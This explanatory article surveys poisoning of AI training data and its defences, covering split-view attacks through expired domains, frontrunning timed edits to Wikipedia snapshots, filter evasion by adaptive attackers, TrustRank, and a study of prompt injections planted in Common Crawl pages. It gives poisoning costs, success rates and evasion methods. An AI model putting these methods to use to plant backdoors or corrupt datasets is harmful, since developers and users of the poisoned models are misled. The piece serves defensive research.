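Checking the content itself is much harder. The CISPA team asked six language models to find defects in Poison Fountain's output, using the same instructions given to human annotators. The best model's agreement with the human labels was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans' agreement with each other was 0.92. Stronger models might do better, but a developer would still have to run them on billions of documents.

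Searching for known poison doesn't work well either. Poison Fountain generates a new document for each request, and none of the defects the annotators confirmed appeared more than once in the 2,000 documents collected. The parts that did repeat were mostly genuine, such as software licences and the names of real functions, so searching for them would turn up a great deal of legitimate material.

The team therefore recommends checking either the accuracy of the content or its provenance. They also suggest using public disclosures, since people often announce on Reddit where they are running these tools. Unlike the school blocklists, a source filter built from these disclosures is aimed at poisoning. Filtering by address remains useful even if the text changes every time a crawler visits, and blocking three sites would have removed all 564 documents.

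If a site sends every AI crawler to Poison Fountain, a developer would also lose nothing by blocking it, because the crawler would never have received the real pages. The developer would lose more if the site forwards only some requests, or if the developer already has real pages from before the owner installed the tool.

This approach depends on people announcing what they are doing, and somebody who wants to poison a model secretly has no reason to publicise their work as protesters do. The CISPA team points out that all three of the sites captured by Common Crawl appeared in Reddit posts, but the team had used those posts to find the sites. They also checked two sites run by Iocaine's developer that no post in their collection had disclosed. Common Crawl held 4,353 distinct documents from those two sites, or 88.5% of all the tool output the team found, and a blocklist based only on the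 Reddit disclosures would have missed them.

### What honest writers lose

The CISPA tests also showed that the filters discard good material. FineWeb's filters kept only 0.3%, or about six, of 2,000 real technical documents from seven open-source software projects, compared with 1.6% of the Poison Fountain text that imitated documentation. The filters therefore didn't keep genuine documentation at a higher rate than the imitation in this test, though both percentages are small and seven projects can't represent all documentation.

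Word lists cause similar problems. C4 drops any page that contains a word from a list of banned terms. People often call this list a blocklist, but it filters pages by their words rather than their source. When the CISPA team generated test pages from Darwin's *The Descent of Man*, the filter rejected about half of them for discussing sexual selection. Dodge and colleagues had already found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) that the list disproportionately removed text from and about minority groups.

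Quality classifiers have biases. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues tested a reconstruction of GPT-3's quality filter on articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, and its scores did not match how factual a text was. The RefinedWeb team avoided trained classifiers, except for identifying languages, and cited Dodge and colleagues when explaining why.

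Address lists can also be wrong. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* reports that the sites its list matched most often included some ordinary blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites. Fewer than a hundred sites were listed by mistake, but they were so large that they made up a significant part of everything the list removed. The researchers corrected these mistakes, but they had inspected only addresses with more than 4,000 matches. If the motoring blog had been listed by mistake and had only a few hundred pages, they would have missed it.

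*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) accepted more of these mistakes on purpose. It blocked a whole site if banned expressions or the names of dating sites appeared on more than a small share of the site's pages. It set these limits low to catch as much harmful material as possible, and acknowledged that the blocklist therefore included many harmless sites. A rule like this could remove a respectable site because of spam in its comments.

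Deduplication can also remove the higher-quality text in a crawl. Penedo and colleagues first tried removing near-copies across all 96 crawls, starting with the newest, which removed about 90% of one crawl from 2013. They trained one model on the text that was kept from that crawl and another on the removed text, which they had deduplicated separately. The model trained on the removed text did better, and the kept text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. The team ultimately deduplicated each crawl separately.

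Newer pipelines try to reduce some of these losses by filtering each subject differently. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes dividing web pages into mathematics, code, science and engineering, other English text, and other languages before applying most filters. Mathematical pages did not go through a quality classifier, and some rules for code applied only if the quality score was also low. This should help keep legitimate documents that look odd by the standards of ordinary prose, but it could equally help Poison Fountain's imitation documentation get through, because it has the same features.

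### Good sites that refuse crawlers

Developers also lose good material before any filter runs, because many sites now refuse AI crawlers. Site owners usually do this through robots.txt, a file listing which parts of a site crawlers may visit. It is only a request, but some developers respect it. Services such as Cloudflare can also block crawlers directly, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen this option by July 2025. It also cites *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024), which found that over 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4 had become fully restricted within about a year.

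Reputable news sites block AI crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared news sites that had a robots.txt file and found that 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. A quarter of the reputable sites barred more than ten crawlers, and one barred 54. Older copies of the files show that reputable sites added restrictions quickly between September 2023 and May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites with any restrictions stayed below 10%.

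Following robots.txt can therefore raise the share of misinformation sites in a crawl. Suppose a crawl would otherwise contain equal numbers of reputable and misinformation sites, and the developer drops every site that bars any AI crawler. By the study's percentages, 40 of every 100 reputable sites would remain, compared with about 91 of every 100 misinformation sites. Misinformation sites would then make up 69% of the total instead of 50%. The real effect is likely to be smaller, since a site may bar one company's crawler and allow another's.

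An allowlist avoids this shift because it never includes the misinformation sites, but many of the sites that a developer would most like to include do not allow crawling. The developer can pay for a licence, use copies made before the site disallowed crawling, or do without. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a strict form of the last option. Its team took two existing web collections and removed every address whose site barred Common Crawl's crawler as of July 2024, including pages that Common Crawl had collected earlier. As a copyright precaution, they also removed every site without a robots.txt file, which would have excluded the motoring blog if its owner had never created one.

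## How does poison get into sources the filter trusts?

Poison can get into a trusted source in four main ways: the domain passes to a new owner, outsiders can add content to its pages, the existing owner turns hostile, or the server sends crawlers a different page from the one people see. In each case, the filter may rate the site's past record accurately and still admit poison.

Most of the available figures come from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which measured how much training data an attacker could poison by buying lapsed domains and by timing edits to Wikipedia.

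### Domains that change hands

Domain names are leased, so if the motoring blog's owner stops paying the renewal fee, the registration lapses and anyone can buy the domain. Allowlists, datasets and links on other sites still point to the address, but the new owner controls what appears there.

The problem is worst for datasets that list addresses instead of storing content. LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image models, lists about five billion image addresses, each with a caption taken from the web. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing them would raise privacy and copyright problems, so each user downloads them separately, perhaps years after the maintainers collected the list. An attacker can buy a listed domain that has expired and serve new images from it, which users then download with the original captions, since those are part of the published list.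 Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets, three of celebrity faces and seven of captioned images. They looked up every domain in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They checked which expired domains a registrar would sell, leaving out those already held by resellers. The table gives their results for six of the datasets. The last two columns are minimum figures.

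| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
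| LAION-2B-en (part of LAION-5B) | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

An attacker can start by buying the domains that host the most images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 and 75,000 images respectively. Older datasets generally have more lapsed domains, but new ones have them too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Some of its domains had lapsed while its maintainers were collecting the dataset, which took nearly a year.

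These purchases would be pointless if nobody still downloaded the datasets, so the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each one with an error message instead of an image. The domains received about 15 million requests a month, many from ordinary crawlers. The team therefore counted a computer as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains, and if those images made up at least half of its requests to those domains. For Conceptual Captions 3M, this rule reduced the count from 2,401 computers a month to 64. In total, the team counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

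The researchers tested such an attack on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing only images on domains that were for sale. Six of ten attacks made a model give a chosen picture the wrong label, and nine of another ten made a safety filter flag an innocent picture as explicit. Each attack used 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains needed for each group of ten attacks cost less than $1,000 in total. The researchers didn't need to change any captions, because they could choose images whose existing captions suited the attack.

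Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out this attack. They searched Conceptual Captions 3M for domains that had changed both owner and images, and the only match belonged to a reseller that answered every request with an advertisement. They also found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but they examined only a sample of a few thousand of the more than four million domains with at least one changed image.

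### Checking that the content is the same

If the maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of each image along with its address, the download tool discards any image that doesn't match its hash. This stops split-view poisoning, provided the maintainer computed the hashes before the attacker took over the address.

The check also rejects images that have changed for innocent reasons, since resizing or re-encoding a picture changes its hash. Carlini and colleagues measured this loss using the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, which they had kept from 2018. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Requiring a match would therefore discard 1.8 million of the available images, or about 62%, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes slightly, would keep more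 of them, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

Publishing hashes doesn't help unless somebody checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but the team found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. After the team contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets, six datasets added hashes: Conceptual Captions 3M and its larger successor, LAION-400M, and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also wrote an optional hash check for img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

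According to Carlini and colleagues, the LAION-400M maintainers made the hashes optional because many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. Three other datasets came out after the first version of the paper, and none had hashes. The conference's reviewers complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The team replied that every large-scale dataset of the previous decade lacked those checks.

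LAION (2024), the non-profit behind the LAION datasets, says it computed hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023 because of the poisoning study. It later compared the hashes with lists of known child abuse images and removed 2,236 links without having to open them. LAION-5B had been public since 2022, so LAION can't use the hashes to tell whether an image changed before March 2023.

Large datasets still come as lists of web addresses. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B that also distributes links instead of images. No one seems to have published a repeat of the domain survey in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether poisoning 0.01% of a current dataset would cost more or less than $60.

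Text corpora built from Common Crawl are less exposed to this attack, because the archive keeps its own copy of each page. Somebody who buys the motoring blog's domain can't alter the copies from earlier crawls, but the next crawl will collect whatever the new owner has published. Hashes don't help there, because a new crawl is meant to collect new content.

A developer could instead check whether the domain has changed owners. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) proposes such a rule for websites that load scripts from other sites. The rule would refuse requests to any recently registered domain, even one on an allowlist, and a variant would apply only to domains that had expired and then been bought by someone new. The paper cites a case in which criminals re-registered the domain of an analytics service discontinued in 2014. More than 40 online shops were still loading the service's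 script, and the criminals used it to steal card details.

For a training corpus, this would mean treating a re-registered domain as a new source with no track record. That would sometimes be a mistake, as with two domains in Conceptual Captions 3M that seemed to have new owners but whose old owners had only let the registration lapse temporarily. The rule could also miss a private sale, because the registration need not lapse.

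*Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) explains that Maven Central, a large public library of Java software, lets whoever controls a domain publish packages under the matching name. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can therefore release new versions of packages that programmers have relied on for years. People building a code corpus from well-known packages would have no reason to reject these versions.

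### Pages that outsiders can edit

Strangers can add text to a trusted site through its comment section, and on Wikipedia they can change the article itself. Wikipedia's editors remove most vandalism quickly, often within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random moment is unlikely to end up in training data.

Developers normally get Wikipedia's text from the complete snapshots it publishes, because it forbids crawling the live site. When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, English Wikipedia made a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in numerical order, taking nearly a day, and reached each article at about the same point in every run. An attacker could therefore estimate when the snapshot would reach a given article and edit it shortly beforehand, which the team calls frontrunning poisoning. Even if editors undo the change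 an hour later, the snapshot permanently keeps the bad version.

How often this would work depends on how well an attacker can predict when an article will be copied and how long a bad edit survives. The team estimated both from public records, without editing anything. To work out when each article in a past snapshot had been copied, they looked at the last edit the snapshot included and the first one it left out. The copying time had to fall between the two, and their estimates of it were off by at most 27 minutes on average. Predictions for the next snapshot were usually off by no more than another 30 minutes, so an attacker could typically predict the copying time to within an hour.

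For the second, they collected all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and searched the editors' comments for words that mark a reversal. They assumed that each reversal undid the edit just before it. About 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit they undid.

An edit fails if it comes too late for the snapshot, or so early that somebody undoes it first. The estimated success rate is the average over all articles of

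(1 if the edit is in time, otherwise 0) × (1 − chance that somebody has undone it by the time of copying).

The exact time of copying is uncertain, so the team used the earliest possible time to decide whether an edit was late and the latest possible time to decide whether it had survived. Both choices lower the estimate. They then tried different amounts of lead time and concluded that, with the best one, an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles if there were no other defences.

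An attempted edit has a 6.5% chance of getting into the snapshot, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles would need about 3,850 edits, compared with about 6,300 comments on pages that accept them. Only the comment figure accounts for the developer's later filters. Several thousand bad edits in a day would attract attention, and Carlini and colleagues expect bans and limits on editing to keep any real attack well below 6.5%. But an attacker interested in a few particular articles could try each one repeatedly.

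Wikipedias in other languages are often easier targets. The team repeated the calculation for 35 of them, and 22 had a higher rate than English. The rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so the timing is easier to predict. Developers of multilingual models also tend to depend more on Wikipedia, because those languages have less other text.

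### Making the attacker's edit last longer

A frontrunning attack needs the bad edit to stay up for only a short time, so the defence is to force the attacker to keep it up for longer. One way is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker who doesn't know when an article will be copied has to keep the edit in place for the whole run. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so Carlini and colleagues estimate that a random order spread over 24 hours would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or roughly 90%, of articles.

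The remaining 10% isn't directly comparable with the 6.5% they calculated for an attack on the existing system, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that the defence makes things worse. The 6.5% is deliberately cautious, while the 10% uses an average that a few very slow reversals can pull up. It may be better to compare the 6.5% with the 32% of reversals that took over an hour, since an attacker who can predict the time to within an hour might hope for a success rate close to that.

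The other defence is to delay the release. Wikipedia could copy every article, wait a day, apply any corrections trusted editors make in that time, and then publish the snapshot. In the team's data, editors had undone about half of the vandalism after five minutes and 90% after a day. Waiting a day would therefore leave about a fifth as much vandalism as waiting five minutes, and would work even if the attacker knew the exact schedule. It would help less with rarely read articles and languages with few editors, and it would not remove false statements that every editor finds plausible.

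Carlini and colleagues told researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, about the weakness and suggested both defences. The Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots.

A delay also depends on somebody correcting the page while the developer waits, and evidence from the wider web suggests that planted text often stays up. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) studied 9,676 Common Crawl pages containing prompt injections, which are instructions meant to change the behaviour of an AI system that reads the page. Archived copies of the pages from different dates showed that many of the instructions had been there for a long time. Prompt injections have a different purpose from training poison, but they show how long planted text can last, and waiting a day would achieve very little on pages like these.

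Domain reputation doesn't stop either of Carlini and colleagues' attacks. An attacker who buys a lapsed domain inherits the previous owner's good record. Wikipedia's record is accurate and the site remains reliable on the whole, but a score for the entire domain can't distinguish an article from a version poisoned ten minutes later. Raising the required score would remove many obscure sites and leave Wikipedia in place.

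### Hostile owners and pages made for crawlers

A site's owner can also misuse its good reputation. Some do so openly, such as those who forward crawlers to Poison Fountain. Others may buy a trusted business in order to misuse it. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* describes an attacker who bought the company behind an add-on for WordPress, a popular website program. The add-on had more than 20,000 active installations, and the attacker released an update containing a hidden way into the sites that used it. A check for lapsed domains would miss such a purchase if the company's domain stayed registered.

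A hostile server can also send one page to crawlers and another to everyone else, a practice known in web search as cloaking. Crawlers are often easy to identify. In the expired-domain study, 77% of the traffic carried the identifying text built into img2dataset. A person who visits a cloaked site to decide whether to allowlist it would see only the harmless page.

Comparing hashes detects this only if the maintainer received the clean page and a later user receives the poisoned one. A developer could fetch a sample of pages with both the crawler and an ordinary browser and compare the results, although many sites show different visitors different text for harmless reasons.

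### What search engines found out about reputation

For more than twenty years, search engines have dealt with people who exploit a site's good reputation. PageRank, Google's original method of ranking pages, counted each link as a vote and gave more weight to votes from important pages. Spammers responded by building link farms, large numbers of bogus pages that all link to the page the spammer wants to promote.

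Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed starting from a small set of sites that a person had checked. Their method assumes that good sites rarely link to bad ones, so trust can pass along links from the checked sites to others. It computes the scores by repeating

t = α × T × t + (1 − α) × d

where t is the list of trust scores and T divides each site's score equally among the sites it links to. The list d gives the checked sites a fixed share of trust and all others none. They set α to 0.85, so trust weakened by 15% with each link.

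They tried this on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. One of them examined 1,250 candidates by hand and kept 178 as trusted starting points. These sites had to be free of spam and controlled by a clearly identifiable organisation, such as a university or a company, because such sites seemed less likely to deteriorate. They then checked a separate sample of 748 sites, of which 135 were spam. They divided all the sites into twenty groups by PageRank, and again by trust score. Almost 20% of the sample in the second-highest PageRank group was spam, but there was virtually none in the five groups with the highest trust scores.

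TrustRank worked well against spam designed for PageRank, but Gyöngyi and colleagues described how spammers could get round it. Spammers could post links on unmoderated message boards to gain some of the boards' trust. They could also set up a "honey pot", a site with useful material that honest people link to, and hide links to spam in it. When judging the sample, the team had to leave out 22 sites that hosted personal home pages, because too many different people wrote on each one to judge the whole site good or bad.

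Google was still dealing with similar tricks two decades later. *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced policies against buying an expired domain and reusing it mainly to manipulate search rankings, and against "site reputation abuse", in which outsiders publish material on an established site to benefit from its ranking. That September, Google clarified that trying to circumvent its policies could itself get a site ranked lower or removed from the results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Web Search Spam Policies* (2024).

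This history suggests that a good reputation becomes worth buying or borrowing once a ranking system rewards it. Reputation may still help a developer judge a source. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found fewer planted instructions on the 10,000 most popular domains than on less popular ones, and a sharp rise beyond the 100,000th. Exceptions near the top included job listings, web hosting and shopping sites, where outsiders often supply much of the text. The people who planted these instructions probably weren't trying to get past a popularity filter, so the pattern might weaken if developers began to use one.

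The comparison between search and training data doesn't hold for unknown sites. According to Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), moving offending material to another established site may create the same problem there. Moving it to a new domain with no reputation is far less likely to be a problem, because the material no longer benefits from an established site's reputation. Gyöngyi and colleagues were similarly unconcerned about the 13 million sites in their data that had no incoming links. Their method couldn't tell good from bad among these sites, but they considered this "not critical" because search engines ranked them all near the bottom.

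Training documents aren't ranked the way search results are, so unless the developer weights them by source, one from an unknown domain counts as much as one from a famous newspaper. A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor. The developer has to include the unlinked sites, exclude them or give them less weight, and many of them are honest sites like the motoring blog.

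Mistakes are also easier to correct in search than in model training. Search spam has to appear near the top of the results to be profitable, so users and competitors can see and report it. Google can then lower the site's ranking, which gives an owner who depends on visitors from Google a reason to clean it up. Poisoned training data can affect a model without anyone seeing the page it came from, and removing the page afterwards doesn't change a model that has already trained on it.

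Poisoners have one disadvantage compared with spammers, who can check a page's ranking every day and adjust the page. A poisoner who targets a private corpus may have to wait months for the model to come out, and even then may not be able to tell whether the poison got in.

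## Why does a filter that passes its tests fail against an attacker who knows it?

Developers usually test a filter on existing attacks, most of which are older than the filter. An attacker who knows the filter can try something that wasn't in the test, so even an accurate test result may give little idea of what that attacker could do.

### The attacker moves second

Let F be the set of all data that a filter accepts. The developer fixes F first. The attacker then chooses some poison P, up to a budget of k items, and H(P) is the harm P does to the model after the filter has removed whatever it rejects. A test on an old attack measures H(P_old), which is the harm from one particular choice. A developer who expects an informed attacker needs to know

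max H(P), over every P that has at most k items and lies inside F.

This maximum is taken over a set of choices that includes whatever survives the filter from an old attack of the same size, so H(P_old) can't exceed it. Testing on old attacks therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Adding more old attacks may raise that bound, but it can't show that the maximum is low.

Suppose a program estimates the price of a used car by averaging 100 adverts, half priced at £9,000 and half at £11,000, which gives £10,000. A seller who wants a higher estimate adds ten fake adverts at £30,000 each, which raises it to £11,818. The developer responds with a filter that drops any price more than £2,000 away from £10,000. When the developer repeats the attack as a test, the filter removes all ten fakes and keeps every genuine advert, and the estimate returns to £10,000.

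A seller who knows the limit will ask £12,000 instead. All ten fakes now pass, and the estimate becomes

(100 × 10,000 + 10 × 12,000) / 110 ≈ £10,182.

Ten accepted adverts can do at most £182 of harm. Without the filter there would be no limit, because a fake advert can ask any price. The filter is therefore well worth having, but the test found zero harm when an attacker who knew the filter could have done £182.

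A source filter passes everything that appears on the sources it admits. An attacker can use only the admitted sources where they can place material with the money and time they have. If an allowlist contained only sites that no attacker could edit, buy or corrupt, the maximum harm would be zero even if the developer published the list. Most real lists include sites with comment sections or domains that may lapse, so the maximum harm depends on how much money and time an attacker needs to use them.

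### From spam filtering to data poisoning

Dalvi and colleagues described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Their classifier scores each word in a message and adds up the scores. The spammer can lower the total by changing words, but every change has a cost, since a heavily disguised advertisement may no longer sell anything. The spammer's best reply is to find the cheapest set of changes that gets the message through, and make them only if they cost less than the message is worth.

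They showed how to calculate this reply and built a classifier that expects it. In their spam experiments, the new classifier could do much better than an ordinary one. However, they mainly analysed one move by each side, and their spammer assumed the classifier was an ordinary one. A spammer who learned about the new classifier would have a different best reply, so the classifier might have to change again.

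The game also assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the classifier's scores, which Dalvi and colleagues acknowledged is unlikely in practice. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, also called perfect knowledge an unrealistic assumption and asked how much an attacker could find out. They gave efficient methods for reverse-engineering linear classifiers, which add up weighted features much as this spam filter does, and showed that the methods worked on real spam data. An attacker who starts out knowing little about a filter may therefore still learn enough to get past it.

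Security researchers have a more general reason to assume the attacker knows the filter. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) cites Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule from military cryptography that security shouldn't rely on secrecy. Keeping a filter private may slow an attacker down, but results that depend on the attacker's ignorance no longer apply once the details leak.

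Dalvi's spammer alters messages that a trained classifier will judge, whereas a poisoner alters the data that a model will learn from. The order of moves is the same, but if the filter also learns from the training data, the poisoner can change the filter as well as the model.

### Five filters and the attacks designed for them

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested whether filters that had worked against existing poisoning attacks would also work against attacks designed to evade them. They trained one linear classifier to distinguish spam from genuine email in a collection from the energy company Enron, and another to distinguish positive from negative film reviews on IMDB. When trained without poisoned data, the classifiers got 3% of the Enron emails and 12% of the IMDB reviews wrong.

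Koh and colleagues tested five versions of data sanitization, a type of content filter in which the defender removes the most unusual-looking examples before training a classifier. Each version measured unusualness differently. The attacker could add three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones and wanted to make the classifier wrong as often as possible.

| Filter | What it measures | Why carefully chosen poison passes |
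|---|---|---|
| L2 | Distance from the centre of the example's class | The attacker stays just inside the limit |
| Slab | Distance from that centre, counting only the direction between the two class centres | The attacker stays just inside the limit |
| Loss | How badly a model trained on all the data fits the example | Training fits a group of similar examples more closely than a single odd one |
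| SVD | How much of the example lies outside the main patterns in the data | A large enough group becomes one of the main patterns |
| k-NN | Distance to the fifth-nearest example | Nearby poisoned examples count as neighbours |

The last three are vulnerable to repetition. A single strange email has no close neighbours, so the k-NN filter removes it. But if the attacker adds six identical copies, each has five others at a distance of zero and looks normal to the filter, even if the group is far from every genuine email. The filter can detect an isolated oddity, such as a recording error, but it cannot detect when an email's neighbours all come from one attacker.

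Koh and colleagues proved that repeating poisoned points need not weaken an attack on two common kinds of linear classifier, provided the filter's accepted region for each class has no holes or dents. An attacker who can produce a model with many different poisoned points can produce the same model with only two, one in each class, repeated as often as necessary. The attacker therefore has far fewer positions to calculate.

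On the web, deduplication would remove exact copies and many near-copies, but an attacker could avoid some of this by reordering the words in each copy. The classifiers in this experiment use only which words an email contains and how often, so they treat the reordered copies as identical, while a program that searches for identical text does not. Link farms exploit a similar weakness in any source filter that relies on links.

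The L2 and slab filters are harder to fool by repetition, because a small number of poisoned examples barely moves the centre of a class. Koh and colleagues therefore made each filter's limit part of the attacker's calculation. In simplified form, the problem is

maximise the error of the trained model,
where every poisoned example lies inside F,
the number of poisoned examples is at most 3% of the number of clean ones,
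and the model is the result of training on the clean and poisoned examples together.

The last condition makes this difficult to solve because, to judge each possible set of poison, the attacker has to work out what model the defender would get by training on it. Koh and colleagues developed three attacks that handle this differently. The first moves a few poisoned points step by step in whichever direction raises the error most, recalculating the model as it goes. This is slow on large datasets and sometimes gets stuck where no small step improves the attack, even though a better set of poisoned points exists.

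In the second attack, the attacker first chooses a bad model, called a decoy, that makes many errors on the test data but still fits the training data well. The attacker then looks for examples that the filter accepts and that would lead the defender's training to produce the decoy. Fixing the decoy first makes this search much easier, because the attacker no longer has to retrain after every change. The third attack adds a decoy to an earlier method from Steinhardt and colleagues. The original method was fast but couldn't get past the loss filter, because its poison fitted the trained model badly. With a decoy, the attacker can require every poisoned example to fit well.

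A calculated text example may contain a word 0.4 times, which is impossible in a real email. Koh and colleagues dealt with this by randomly rounding the word counts to whole numbers.

With 3% poison and the filters in place, the new attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The same filters had stopped or greatly weakened earlier attacks. On Enron, an older version of the step-by-step attack reached at most 11% error against the loss and SVD filters, and Steinhardt and colleagues' original method reached 10.0% against the loss filter. Adding copies of clean examples with the wrong label raised the error by only about two percentage points. A developer who had tested only these older attacks would have expected less than half the damage an informed attacker could do on Enron.

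The study also found that regularisation can make poisoning more damaging. This common technique limits how much any one example can change a model, so it looks like a natural defence. Koh and colleagues explain that a strongly regularised model is less able to fit the small number of poisoned examples. A more flexible model may be able to learn those examples and leave most of its other answers unchanged.

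These error rates don't transfer to language models. The experiments used small linear classifiers, and the attacker wanted to cause as many errors as possible. A poison rate of around 3% is also unrealistic for a web corpus, as it would mean about 95 million poisoned documents in a corpus the size of the Olmo 3 mix. The difference between the two kinds of test does carry over. Both used the same five filters and allowed the same amount of poison, and only the attacker's knowledge and method changed.

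### Filters that learn from the data they are cleaning

The used-car filter measured distances from £10,000, as if the developer already knew that figure was correct. In practice, the developer would have to calculate the average from all the adverts, including the fakes. With ten fakes this makes little difference. They raise the average enough for the seller to ask £12,200, and the final estimate is £10,200 instead of £10,182.

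With sixty fakes, the seller can ask £13,200 in each. The average of all 160 adverts is then £11,200, so the filter accepts prices from £9,200 to £13,200. It keeps every fake and drops all fifty honest adverts at £9,000. The remaining adverts average £12,200. If the filter had kept measuring from £10,000, sixty fakes could have raised the estimate only to £10,750.

Steinhardt and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They applied the L2 and slab filters together, first with class centres computed from clean data and then with centres computed from the mixture of clean and poisoned data. They call the first an "oracle" defence because a real developer wouldn't have the correct centres. They added up to 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones to the two image datasets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and the other of dogs and fish.

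| Data | Poisoned examples per 100 clean ones | Centres computed from | Error without poison | Error under the strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | Clean data | About 1% | At most 4% |
| Digits | 30 | Poisoned data | About 1% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | 30 | Clean data | About 1% | At most 4% |
| Dogs and fish | 30 | Poisoned data | About 1% | 22% |
| IMDB reviews | 3 | Clean data | 12% | 23% |

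In the digits experiment, the attacker placed nearly all the poison at one point. This moved the centre of one class and rotated the boundaries of the slab, so the filter accepted poison well outside the region that a filter based on clean data would have accepted. The filter still protected both image datasets when there were five or fewer poisoned examples per 100 clean ones.

An attacker can also influence a source filter if it learns from the crawl it is filtering. A reputation score based on links between sites changes when an attacker adds sites and links, and a limit such as "drop the strangest 5% of domains" changes when an attacker adds many even stranger domains. A list that somebody checked before the attack is harder to influence, although it can become outdated. TrustRank starts from such a list, of 178 hand-checked sites, but spreads trust from them through links in the crawl.

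Even when the filter used clean centres, adding 750 poisoned reviews to 25,000 clean IMDB reviews nearly doubled the error. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of distinct words in the reviews, 89,527, most of which have little to do with whether a review is positive. The attacker can vary these words without moving a review far in the one direction that the slab filter measures. The filter therefore accepts a very large region, but the two classes in it are close together.

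### Putting an upper limit on the damage

The damage done by a known attack is only a minimum for the worst case, because a better attack may exist. Steinhardt and colleagues also calculated a maximum. This is easy in the first version of the car example, because no combination of ten accepted adverts can raise the estimate by more than £182. For a trained classifier, they measure the damage by its loss, a number that is higher when the classifier fits the data badly.

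Take any possible model θ, and suppose the attacker can add ε poisoned examples for each clean one. The total loss of θ, divided by the number of clean examples, can't exceed

U(θ) = average loss of θ on the clean data + ε × the largest loss that any example in F can cause θ.

The second term is the loss on the poisoned examples if every one is the worst the filter accepts. The defender picks the model with the lowest total loss, so that model's total is no higher than U(θ). Its loss on the clean data is no higher either, since poisoned examples can't have a negative loss. This limit holds for any θ, so Steinhardt and colleagues search for the θ that makes it lowest. The same search produces an attack, made up of the worst accepted examples it finds along the way.

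When the filter's centres came from clean data and there were 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the calculated upper limits on error were 7% for digits and 10% for dogs and fish. These limits cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, so a filter with a low enough limit doesn't have to be tested against every possible attack. For the Enron and IMDB text, the limit was far above the damage from the best attack found, so the true worst case could be anywhere between them.

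The limits are approximate because they assume that the model does about as well on new data as on its training data, and that the filter doesn't remove important clean examples. The calculation needs a clean dataset, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing filters during design, not as a guarantee for a deployed system. It also doesn't work for neural networks, because an attacker might steer their training towards a bad solution that doesn't have the lowest loss. A developer of a large language model therefore can't simply compute U for a blocklist.

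### How researchers changed their tests

Much of the experience with adaptive tests comes from the related field of adversarial examples, which are inputs, often images, that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a trained model. In one early case, researchers found that a known attack failed against defensive distillation, a method of training classifiers to resist such inputs. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) showed that the attack had failed for superficial reasons and that small changes made it work. The paper advises anyone proposing a defence to find out why an attack fails before treating the failure as evidence that the defence works.

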